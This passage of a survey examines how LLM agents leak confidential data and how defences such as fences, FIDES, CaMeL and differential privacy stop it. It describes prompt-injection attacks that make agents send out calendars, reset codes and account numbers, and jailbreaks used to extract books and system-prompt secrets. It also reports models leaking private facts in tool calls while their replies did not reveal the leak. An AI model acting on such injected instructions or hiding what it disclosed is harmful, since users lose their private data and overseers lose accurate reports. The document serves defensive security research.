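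That last freedom matters in Dongol's Meeting Reply example, where Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the agent an instruction to send the calendar, without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. The reference agent would ignore this email, but it would send the same calendar in response to a genuine request. The attacker has therefore learned only what a meeting request would have revealed, so the agent is relatively secure.

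In the Reset Code example, the agent also has access to a private reset code, and the injection is an instruction to include the code in its reply. No email can make the reference agent send the code, so the leak has no counterpart and the agent is not relatively secure.

This criterion may permit leaks that Alice would not. In Meeting Reply, the agent sent her calendar to somebody who had not asked for a meeting, and Dongol acknowledges that this violates her authorisation. It also does not account for how much an attacker learns from a single attempt. Suppose an agent's task is to tell a caller whether a guessed four-digit PIN is correct, and an injection makes it send the PIN itself. A caller can distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them, so the reference agent has a matching leak and the real agent counts as relatively secure. Yet finding the PIN by guessing could take thousands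 of calls. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the emails in the reference runs may depend only on the attacker's actual emails. The matching guess then cannot depend on the PIN, so the agent fails.

### The fence theorem

Another of Dongol's examples has an agent that looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's web server receives the number. The plan doesn't include fetching anything, so the reference agent reveals nothing. Because the agent can reveal more than the reference agent does, it is not relatively secure.

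The remedy is a fence, a rule that the monitor withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted content. The model may still try to fetch the address, but the monitor denies the call. Dongol's fence theorem generalises this, showing that every plan is relatively secure if the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently revoking every tool an injection can call.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it without changing its own state, and the reference agent waits. At every other step, both agents do the same thing and the monitor gives both the same answer. The two runs therefore contain the same secrets, emails and observations.

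The theorem has several conditions:

- Each injected instruction produces a single tool call. If an instruction could run a whole program, the program might copy a secret into a variable that the plan itself later sends, and the fence would not stop that.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It may put secrets into the arguments of a call, but its decision to obey may not depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
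- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that the agent sends them, but not their timing, and cannot see denied calls. A difference in the number of messages does not count as a leak by itself.
- For agents that run indefinitely, the model must not go on obeying injections for ever.

The proofs also depend on the surrounding software working as assumed. For example, all calls must go through the monitor, and starting a new session must erase everything the model retained from untrusted text. Long-term memory can break the second assumption, because an instruction from that text may carry over into a later session.

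Dongol uses three agents to show where the fence must go. Each plan contains an explicit step, a lock, that withdraws the tool for sending messages:

| Agent | Position of the lock | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | after the email and then a secret | the secret |
| Middle Fence | after the email, before the secret | private data already in memory |
| Early Fence | before the email | nothing |

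This differs from the defence against Spectre, which only needs a barrier just before the leaking code. A prompt injection contains the instruction to make the leaking call, and the model can make that call at any point after reading it.

Alice's assistant has to answer Bob after reading his email, and a fence around the sending tool would prevent that. Relative security does not account for this problem, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and cannot answer either. A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, so Dongol notes that developers must check separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

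### Approving a tool and approving a message

One way to let an agent send messages after reading untrusted text is to ask the user for approval. In Dongol's Tool Approval example, Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then allows the next message regardless of its content. The example also includes an email with an instruction to send private data. If the model follows that instruction after Alice approves her reply but before the plan sends it, the private data is sent. This uses up the approval, so Alice's reply is never sent.

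In Call Approval, the monitor allows only the exact message that Alice approved. An injected call passes only if it is identical to her reply, so the recipient still gets the message she wanted to send. Dongol proves that this is secure against any set of injected instructions that only send messages, provided the model eventually stops obeying them.

The proof assumes that the attacker cannot measure time. If the private data equals the approved reply, the injected call goes out one step earlier than the planned call would have. An attacker who can time the messages learns whether the two are equal, so the verdict depends on what the attacker can see, even though this leak is tiny.

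### Twenty-five agents and their limits

Dongol judged 25 small agents in this way. Ten are secure and nine leak. The verdict on the other six depends on details such as whether the attacker sees refused requests. For example, one agent calls an internal tool that is available only if a private setting is on. The attacker cannot see this tool, so normally nothing leaks, but an error message about a refused call would reveal the setting.

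Some of the ten positive verdicts apply only to the attack in the example. Meeting Reply is secure against the instruction "send your calendar", but Reset Code shows that a different instruction can cause a leak once the agent has more secrets.

One of the six agents uses spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it. Dongol proves that this agent can leak private data under any reversible marking, because some model would react to the marked text exactly as another reacts to the original. Spotlighting works only if the model respects the marks, which the proof cannot establish. In practice, attacks that adapt to the defence they face have bypassed spotlighting and eleven other defences.

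Dongol carried out the proofs, which total about 31,600 lines, in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked all of them. This makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but a person still has to judge whether the definitions describe real agents.

The work does not cover hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without leaking anything, for instance by deleting Alice's mail. It also leaves out side channels, multi-agent systems, planner errors, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The most important omission is agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, such as Alice's assistant, which reads her mail and then decides what to do about it. These agents have no plan fixed in advance, so there is no reference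 agent to compare them with.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, attaches two labels to each piece of data and checks them before every tool call. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. FIDES does not need a plan fixed in advance.

When the agent combines data, the labels combine as well. The result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and David another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text derived from both:

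{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, David} = {Bob, Carol}

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first lets an agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data has influenced that action. The second lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Under the second policy alone, a stranger's email could still make Alice's assistant send messages, but the assistant could not send her bank statement to the stranger.

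One untrusted email in the context makes everything the model then writes untrusted, so the first policy would block all further messages. FIDES therefore stores the email's text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name to have the software forward the text, which the model never reads. If the task requires a summary, a second model without access to tools reads the text and stores the summary in another variable. Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern.

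When the next step depends on what an email says, the second model can be restricted to answering yes or no, for example on whether the email requests a meeting. An attacker may cause a wrong answer, but a single bit is too small to carry an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and adds attacks hidden in the data. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that puts everything into one context, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for both. The percentages show how many tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

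| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The attack figures leave out cases that the benchmark counted as successful attacks but the team, after inspecting them, did not. The policy checks stopped every attack on both agents. Under these checks, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent. With o1, a stronger model, the advantage grew to 16 points.

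Some of the remaining failures are by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Because the file is untrusted, the policy blocks the resulting payment even though the user asked for it. A better model would still fail these tasks, because the policy blocks the payment whether or not the instructions are malicious.

FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, a property weaker than noninterference that covers the data in a message but not the agent's choice of which message to send. In Dongol's Tagged Branch example, an agent sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on an answer that a model without tools has computed from private notes. Both numbers are public, so both messages pass the check on their contents, but the choice between them reveals something about the notes. Costa and colleagues accept this because they consider noninterference too restrictive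 for agents.

### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, uses similar labels but returns to a fixed plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL fixes a flaw in his dual-LLM pattern. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in her meeting notes. In the dual-LLM pattern, the model without tools extracts the address. If an attacker has added text to the notes, that model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there.

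In CaMeL, the first model receives only Alice's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A special interpreter runs this program and records where each variable's value came from, so before it sends the document, it can detect that the address came from the notes. A policy might then allow the message only if Alice already trusts the address, and otherwise ask her to approve it. Willison welcomed this as the first credible defence that does not rely on more AI, but he worried that users would have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who constantly have to approve actions eventually approve everything.

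Later tests confirm that CaMeL is secure but makes agents less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which does not require a fixed plan, completed 59.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) suggests that the older test cases are no longer a useful measure of how well recent models resist attacks. On a selection of them, no attack succeeded, even without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5 percent but completed only 27.5 percent of the tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let 7.5 percent of attacks through but completed 90 percent of the tasks. A developer who can tolerate an occasional successful attack might reasonably prefer PromptArmor. Even 2.5 percent would be too high for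 a bank, where an attacker can try thousands of times.

### Gaps between the labelled parts

A system that tracks labels protects data only in the flows it tracks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The first occurs when a secret condition determines whether a program assigns a value to a variable. CaMeL updates the variable's label only if the assignment takes place. If the program skips it, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. The second gap is in an ordinary loop that runs outside the interpreter and reruns a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocks the program can depend on a secret, so an attacker could extract the secret one bit at a time through repeated attempts.

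Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and checked the proofs in Lean, another proof assistant. The theorem guarantees that a result labelled public does not depend on secret inputs. This is consistent with the finding that useful agents violate noninterference, because programmers can still relax a label, but they must do so explicitly, where a reviewer can see it.

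Because a model's answers are random, the theorem compares probabilities instead of single runs. It also tolerates one kind of leak, since a secret may influence whether the program finishes. Garby and colleagues put a limit on this leak. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of everything an observer might see under two different secrets, and let div be the probability that the program does not finish. The statistical distance Δ between μ and ν then satisfies:

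Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

If the program fails to finish in 2 percent of runs with one secret and 4 percent with the other, the distance is at most 3 percent. If it always finishes, the distance is zero.

In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an agent written in this language succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

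Protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a hidden instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The first two agents treated this text as data, but the second included it in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the copy. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

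Their solution sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, much as programmers do to prevent SQL injection. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 percent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and in none with the separate channels. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. The team ran CaMeL without security policies. Such policies could have blocked more tasks.

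*Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, can relax the two FIDES policies by allowing a message if either one permits it. Alice could then have her bank statement sent to a new accountant who is not on the list of readers, as long as no untrusted text has influenced the message. This is robust declassification, which permits a disclosure only if an attacker could not have steered it. It still does not help with Bob, because his own email prompts the reply about Alice's calendar. Somebody would have to decide to let his email influence that reply.

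### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a rule that users can apply without mathematics. If an agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally, an attacker can trick it into sending out the data. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid this combination.

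Dongol's account-number example fits this rule. The agent has private data from the start. It is secure if it can only read the inbox or only fetch web pages, but it leaks if it can do both, so a security team that approved each tool separately would miss the leak.

The fence applies Willison's rule over time. The agent may have all three abilities during a task, but it loses outside communication before the untrusted content can influence the model. This is less restrictive than removing a tool, because the agent can still send messages before it reads anything from outside. The fence also requires a complete list of the ways the agent can communicate. Willison points out that loading an image or offering a link to click can pass on stolen data. Dongol therefore assumes that showing Alice a reply has no effect that the attacker can see.

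*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) extends the principle from leaks to other harmful actions. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper proposes several designs that achieve this by limiting what the agent can do. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. On this view, a company that wants a guarantee should build separate agents for invoices and appointments, for example, instead of one assistant for everything.

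### Verified code and unverified answers

All these guarantees rely on ordinary software, such as the monitor, the interpreter and the libraries they use. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough for people to examine completely, and AI has begun to relax that limit. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

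These proofs concern properties such as the absence of memory errors, and do not establish that a monitor checks every tool call. But they show that people can now verify much more of the code around a model. Garby and colleagues have gone further by proving security properties of the program that calls the model in their own system.

These proofs do not establish that an agent's answers are true. Dongol represents the model's intended work, such as writing a summary, as an arbitrary function of the agent's memory, and the fence theorem holds for any such function. If Alice asks how many painkillers she may take after her operation, an agent that tells her a dangerous dose can be as secure as one that tells her the right dose.

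The proofs also do not show that an answer is harmless. They assume the user's request is trusted, so Alice's fraudulent letter passes every check.

Finally, an answer may not be what the user wanted. Costa and colleagues mention an email that instructs the model that has no tools to produce an empty summary. They could prevent this by requiring the summary to be trusted, but then the agent could no longer pass on summaries of a stranger's email. Without that requirement, Alice's colleague receives an empty message, and the log contains only permitted calls.

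## Confidentiality of training data, prompts and conversations

The proofs about agents cover secrets that an agent reads while it works. A language model can also disclose text from its training data or instructions from its system prompt. A user may infer a secret by combining answers that each look harmless, and someone monitoring network traffic may guess the topic of an encrypted conversation. The classic definition of confidentiality fits some of these cases much better than others.

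### Differential privacy

Suppose Alice described an operation in an online forum, and a company trained a model on a copy of the forum. Nobody can look up her post in the trained model, because training only adjusts the model's numerical parameters slightly in response to each text. For the same reason, the company cannot put an access check on that one post. But the post influenced the parameters somewhat, and a person who can query or inspect the model might detect that influence.

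Differential privacy, which Dwork and others introduced in 2006, puts a limit on this influence. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every such pair and every set S of models that training might produce:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

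If ε and δ are small, training with Alice's post produces any given kind of model about as often as training without it. δ is the extra difference allowed between the two frequencies, and it is zero in the strictest version.

Suppose ε = 2, δ = 0, and an insurer thinks it equally likely that the company did or did not use Alice's record. Anything the insurer then learns from the model can change those odds by a factor of at most e², about 7.39. Odds of 1 to 1 become at most 7.39 to 1, so the insurer's belief can rise from 50 percent to at most 7.39/8.39, or about 88 percent. If the insurer started at 1 percent, it could reach about 7 percent. These limits hold however much computing power and background knowledge the insurer has, which no test against known attacks could establish. They are much weaker than noninterference, under which the insurer's belief would not change at all.

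The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a record is a single post and Alice mentioned her operation in seven of them, the limit for all seven together is ε = 14. The odds could then change by a factor of about 1.2 million, and a prior of 50 percent could rise above 99.9999 percent. This is an upper bound and the real leak may be much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out anything that Alice would worry about. The company could strengthen the guarantee by treating everything Alice wrote as one record, although that would not cover her friends' posts wishing her a quick recovery.

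### A model trained with differential privacy

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained in this way from the start, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ordinary training calculates how each example should change the parameters and applies the average. The private version limits the size of each example's contribution and adds random noise. It needs very large batches, here about 518,000 examples per step, so that the noise does not obscure what the examples have in common.

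In VaultGemma, the protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team packed documents into sequences of this length, so a sequence may contain several short documents or only part of a long one. Some documents entered the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record, so it has the same gap as in the example of Alice's seven posts.

The team tested whether the model had memorised its training data by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and comparing each continuation with the passage's next 50 tokens. They found no exact or close matches. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison, all trained without differential privacy, had memorised a detectable amount.

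The protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8 percent for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues put its overall usefulness at the level of non-private models from about five years earlier. A developer can avoid most of this loss by applying differential privacy only when fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new data). The guarantee then covers only the new data, and the model may already have memorised personal details from its original training data.

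Differential privacy serves the purpose of confidentiality but defines it differently. It limits what anyone can learn from any one record, rather than specifying who is authorised to read it, and deliberately lets the model learn what many records have in common.

### Memorised books

VaultGemma was the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start. For larger models, the evidence comes from attempts to recover training text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a text if its parameters store the text in some form, and someone extracts the text by getting the model to reproduce it.

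In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. They recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused to continue the text until the researchers jailbroke them.

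These figures are close to a worst case. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of the experiments recovered no more than 10 percent. The team also chose different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the four companies. But the result shows that refusal training and output filters had not removed the text. The method still worked on some of the systems when the team published after a 90-day waiting period.

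*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, after being fine-tuned on some novels, reproduced up to 85 or 90 percent of other books. Cooper, who also worked on the study of the four commercial models, considers this measurement invalid. It counted any run of five consecutive words that also appeared somewhere in the book, while the usual minimum in this field is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A model can write "two cups on the table" without having seen the novel. The measurement also pooled the runs from 100 answers to each prompt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries, which may have given away some of the wording.

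Cooper agrees that some of the matching passages, which ran to hundreds of words, are real extraction, and that fine-tuning can bring out text that a model would otherwise not produce. Cooper disputes the study's account of how much of each book the models had memorised. This disagreement has practical consequences because people planning copyright lawsuits have asked Cooper about the paper.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much short matches can overstate memorisation. They used OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, and compared Wikipedia passages from its training data with similar passages written later. The model correctly continued 7.54 percent of the training passages for 10 tokens. It would also correctly continue about 1.84 percent of passages it had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent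 memorisation was just predictable text. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent.

The same paper shows that a model can memorise a text that nobody could extract in practice. If the model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻²¹, a 95 percent chance requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Such a low probability can still be evidence of memorisation if the model is far less likely to produce comparable new text. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably recover only 12.3 percent of the book word for word. Cryptographers similarly call a key secret because guessing it would take too long.

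The experiments show that models can disclose training text, but this breaches confidentiality only if somebody was entitled to keep the text from the reader, as with a medical letter mistakenly posted on a public website. Recovering *Harry Potter* from a model does not meet that condition, because anyone may buy and read the book; its publisher's objection is to copying. Vassilev and colleagues list data extraction among privacy compromises. For most text collected from the web, nobody has recorded who is authorised to read it, so the classic definition of confidentiality applies only where somebody can supply the missing policy.

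### Secrets in the system prompt

A secret in the context is easier to study, because the experimenter can put it there and knows who should not get it. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character string and an instruction to protect it. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing the string. It succeeded with 296 models, or 82 percent.

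The classic definition applies here unchanged, because the developer is allowed to know the string and the user is not. Comparing the string with the model's answers shows whether it has reached the user. A random string of this length cannot appear in an answer by chance, so the test avoids the false matches that complicate research on memorised books. The figure's weakness is that a model counted as leaking after a single disclosure, so 82 percent is the share of models that disclosed the string to a persistent attacker at least once, not the share of attempts that worked.

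Serpa and colleagues advise developers not to store secrets in system prompts and to enforce critical rules outside the model. For example, the software can check a user's permissions before it adds a document to the context. *Just Ask* (2026), which describes automated extraction of system prompts from leading models, concludes that keeping them secret is "not achievable with current technology". Some vendors do not consider system prompts secret.

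A model may leak a secret even if it refuses to reveal it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models with four different secret numbers, asking for each number in five increasingly insistent ways. The models refused all 160 requests. But the numbers still influenced what the models wrote on other occasions, and the researchers' decoding programs could detect traces of them. More capable models seemed to leak more, but with only eight models, leaving out either of two particular ones made the relationship statistically insignificant. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) studies the same kind of leak using single words as the secrets.

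A filter that looks for the secret would find nothing in these answers, but they would still count as leaks under noninterference. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much an observer can learn. A few hints could reveal a number below 100 because it has so few possible values, but faint traces of a long password may never be enough to reconstruct it.

### Private facts in tool calls

A model often needs private facts to do its work, so the developer cannot simply keep them out of the context. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, distinguish access to a fact from authorisation to pass it on. For example, Alice's assistant must read her calendar to find a free evening for a dinner reservation, but that does not entitle it to tell the restaurant about the operation listed there. Ordinary tool permissions determine whether the assistant may use the restaurant's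 booking form, but not what it may write in the field for special requests.

Dong and colleagues tested this with five models from DeepSeek and Anthropic. Each model received an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and had to draft a product offer as a tool call. The same prompt contained an untrusted memo that put one of six levels of pressure on the model to include these facts. There were also four developer policies, ranging from no rule to an explicit ban. Testing every combination took 24 sessions per model, or 120 in total. A session counted as a leak if any of the four facts appeared in the tool call.

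| Policy shown to the model | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| No rule | 20 of 30 |
| Share as little data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four facts without authorisation | 14 of 30 |
| The same ban, tied to purpose and recipient, and taking precedence over any memo | 8 of 30 |

The models leaked in 40 of the 90 sessions in which they were given a rule. When they leaked, they disclosed an average of 3.25 of the four facts. The strictest policy stopped both DeepSeek models from leaking, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. A developer who tested the policy only on DeepSeek would have wrongly concluded that it also worked on Claude.

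Across all policies, the share of sessions with a leak ranged from 20.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's figure is low partly because the testing software could not find a usable tool call in 10 of its 24 answers and counted these as sessions without a leak. Of the other 14, five leaked (36 percent). The study used a single task and ran each combination of model, pressure and policy only once, so it shows that the failure exists but not how common it is in real products. The software also captured the tool calls before they could send anything.

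The models' explanations did not reliably show what they had done. A search of the 26 sessions in which a DeepSeek model leaked found no phrases about making an exception to the policy. Someone who read only the reply, and not the tool call, would probably not have noticed the leak.

Dong and colleagues also tested for leaks in which no fact appears word for word. They changed only the customer's income, from 75,000 to 175,000 and 275,000 dollars, and checked whether this affected the product tier that the two DeepSeek models chose. The models chose the standard tier in all 60 calls. When the policy allowed income to determine the tier, they followed it in all 30 calls, so the test could detect an effect. This design resembles the definition of noninterference, which also compares runs that differ only in the secret. But the wording of the tool calls varied even when the income stayed the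 same, so a simple comparison would have indicated a leak almost every time. When a model's wording varies randomly, experimenters have to test whether two runs differ more than chance would explain.

The paper proposes a program that checks every value in a tool call before the call runs. The program looks up whether the policy allows a fact from that source to go to that recipient, for that purpose and in that field. It blocked every forbidden call in 12 recorded sessions. In a test that mixed forbidden and permitted calls, it blocked nine forbidden calls and let three permitted ones through. It recognises exact copies of a value and certain registered conversions, such as from income to product tier, but it would miss a paraphrase.

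In this experiment, confidentiality keeps its classic meaning, but the access matrix needs more dimensions than Lampson's, and someone still has to specify the access rights in every cell.

### Contextual integrity

According to Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026), which tests how agents leak private facts in conversation with each other, uses medical data as an example. A patient may properly share this data with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see it.

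The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition under which sharing is acceptable). If Alice's assistant books a taxi home after her operation, it has to tell the driver to come to the hospital. If Bob asks for a meeting and the assistant gives him the same address, the disclosure is inappropriate, even though only the recipient and the purpose have changed.

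Contextual integrity goes beyond Saltzer and Schroeder's classic definition, whose test depends on Alice's own wishes. Alice never told her assistant what it may say to taxi drivers, so contextual integrity uses the expectations that people in her position usually have. This provides some of the unwritten policy that a definition of attacks needs, but it makes a breach depend on social judgement.

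Benchmarks such as *CI-Work* (2026) score agents on this judgement. *CI-Work* uses office tasks, such as writing a message to a colleague. Each case usually contains four facts that the recipient needs and four that the agent should withhold. Across nine models, violation rates ranged from 15.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 percent for Grok-3. Agents that passed on more of the necessary facts also tended to disclose more of the sensitive ones, with a correlation of about 0.4.

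A leakage rate is hard to interpret without a measure of usefulness, because an agent can avoid leaks by saying nothing. *PrivacyLens*, an older benchmark, includes a leakage rate adjusted for helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) used it to test models that first had to reason about whether each disclosure was appropriate. They leaked less and became somewhat less helpful, but the adjusted rate still improved.

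*Capable but Careless* (2026) addresses the same problem by calculating a separate leakage rate for the tasks that an agent does not refuse. Suppose an agent refuses 50 of 100 tasks and leaks something in 40 of the others. Its raw leakage rate is 40 percent, but its rate on the tasks it accepts is 80 percent. In the paper's benchmark of fifteen agents that operate a computer, the average raw rate was 67.9 percent. Among the agents that completed more than three quarters of their tasks, the rate on accepted tasks ranged from 14.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an agent can evidently be useful without leaking most of the time.

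More recent models still have the problem. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent based on GPT-6 Astra completed 96.9 percent of ordinary tasks and leaked private information in 45.0 percent of test cases. After repeated runs, the share of cases with at least one leak rose to 54.1 percent. If every case had carried the same independent 45 percent risk, two runs would have produced leaks in about 70 percent of them. The failures must therefore be concentrated in particular cases.

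The leak rate also depended on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra leaked less in the agent framework OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own, while Claude Opus 5 leaked more in OpenClaw than in Anthropic's Claude Code. A confidentiality score for a model alone may therefore be a poor predictor of how much a product that uses it will leak.

The norms are the weakest part of these benchmarks. In *CI-Work*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the cases and judged the answers, so the score measures agreement with that model's standard for what is appropriate to share at work. Agents in that benchmark disclosed more to superiors than to subordinates. The agents may have been too deferential, or real managers may be entitled to more information than the benchmark allows. The payroll auditor Farah did not have this problem, because she could check the company's list of permissions.

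### Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

Even perfect norms for each disclosure would not stop someone from inferring private information by combining several disclosures. Suppose Alice does not mind if Bob knows that she is away on Thursday, that she cannot have lunch that day, or that she needs a lift home. If Bob asks about all three, he will probably guess that she is having an operation. Erik similarly worked out his colleague's salary from a permitted average.

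Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, apply this idea to language models that refuse dangerous questions. Most tests of such models look for a forbidden answer, so the attack either succeeds or fails. Glukhov and colleagues instead consider an "inferential adversary", who asks a series of acceptable questions and draws a conclusion from the answers. They measure success by how much the adversary has learned. If p₀ is the adversary's confidence in the correct answer before the conversation and p₁ the confidence afterwards, the impermissible information leakage is:

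IIL = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

If Bob's confidence that Alice is having an operation rises from 5 to 80 percent, the leakage is 0.8 × log 16, or about 2.2 with natural logarithms. If his confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.8 percent, the increase is also sixteenfold, but the leakage is only about 0.02. The factor p₁ is meant to produce this difference, because an adversary who still considers the truth very unlikely has learned little of use.

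In an experiment, Glukhov and colleagues had small models question a larger one that had filters on its input and output. The test used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry. Combining permitted answers produced more leakage than a standard jailbreak in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. With one of the small models, for example, leakage in biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak. The filters also raised fewer alarms, unsurprisingly, because few of the individual questions and answers were objectionable. The models date from 2024, so the figures don't show how much current models would leak, but the argument does not depend on a particular model.

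The paper also proves that preventing such inferences makes a model less useful. Suppose one answer can leak at most 0.5, and the provider wants to limit the expected leakage to 0.05. It can send the real answer 10 percent of the time and an empty one otherwise, but honest users then get only a tenth of the benefit. If the limit applies to ten questions together and their leaks add up, the provider can send only 1 percent of the real answers. Another method might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues show that any method that enforces such a limit also restricts what honest users can learn about closely related questions.

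Glukhov and colleagues compare the limit's role to that of ε in differential privacy, where the losses from repeated queries also accumulate. Researchers have identified individuals in datasets stripped of names by combining the details that remained. Data holders had believed that deleting the names would protect people.

A provider might try to avoid this loss by examining all of one person's questions together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) proves that this cannot work well if attackers can spread their requests over new accounts that look like those of ordinary users.

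The classic definition of confidentiality fits some secrets better than others. Alice's operation is confidential in the ordinary sense, and Bob has learned of it without authorisation even though every answer was permitted. Hazardous knowledge has no owner like Alice. Much of it is in libraries, and the provider wants to withhold it from people with bad intentions, whom the provider cannot identify. Here the mathematics of confidentiality is used for a different purpose, to prevent misuse.

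### Topics inferred from encrypted traffic

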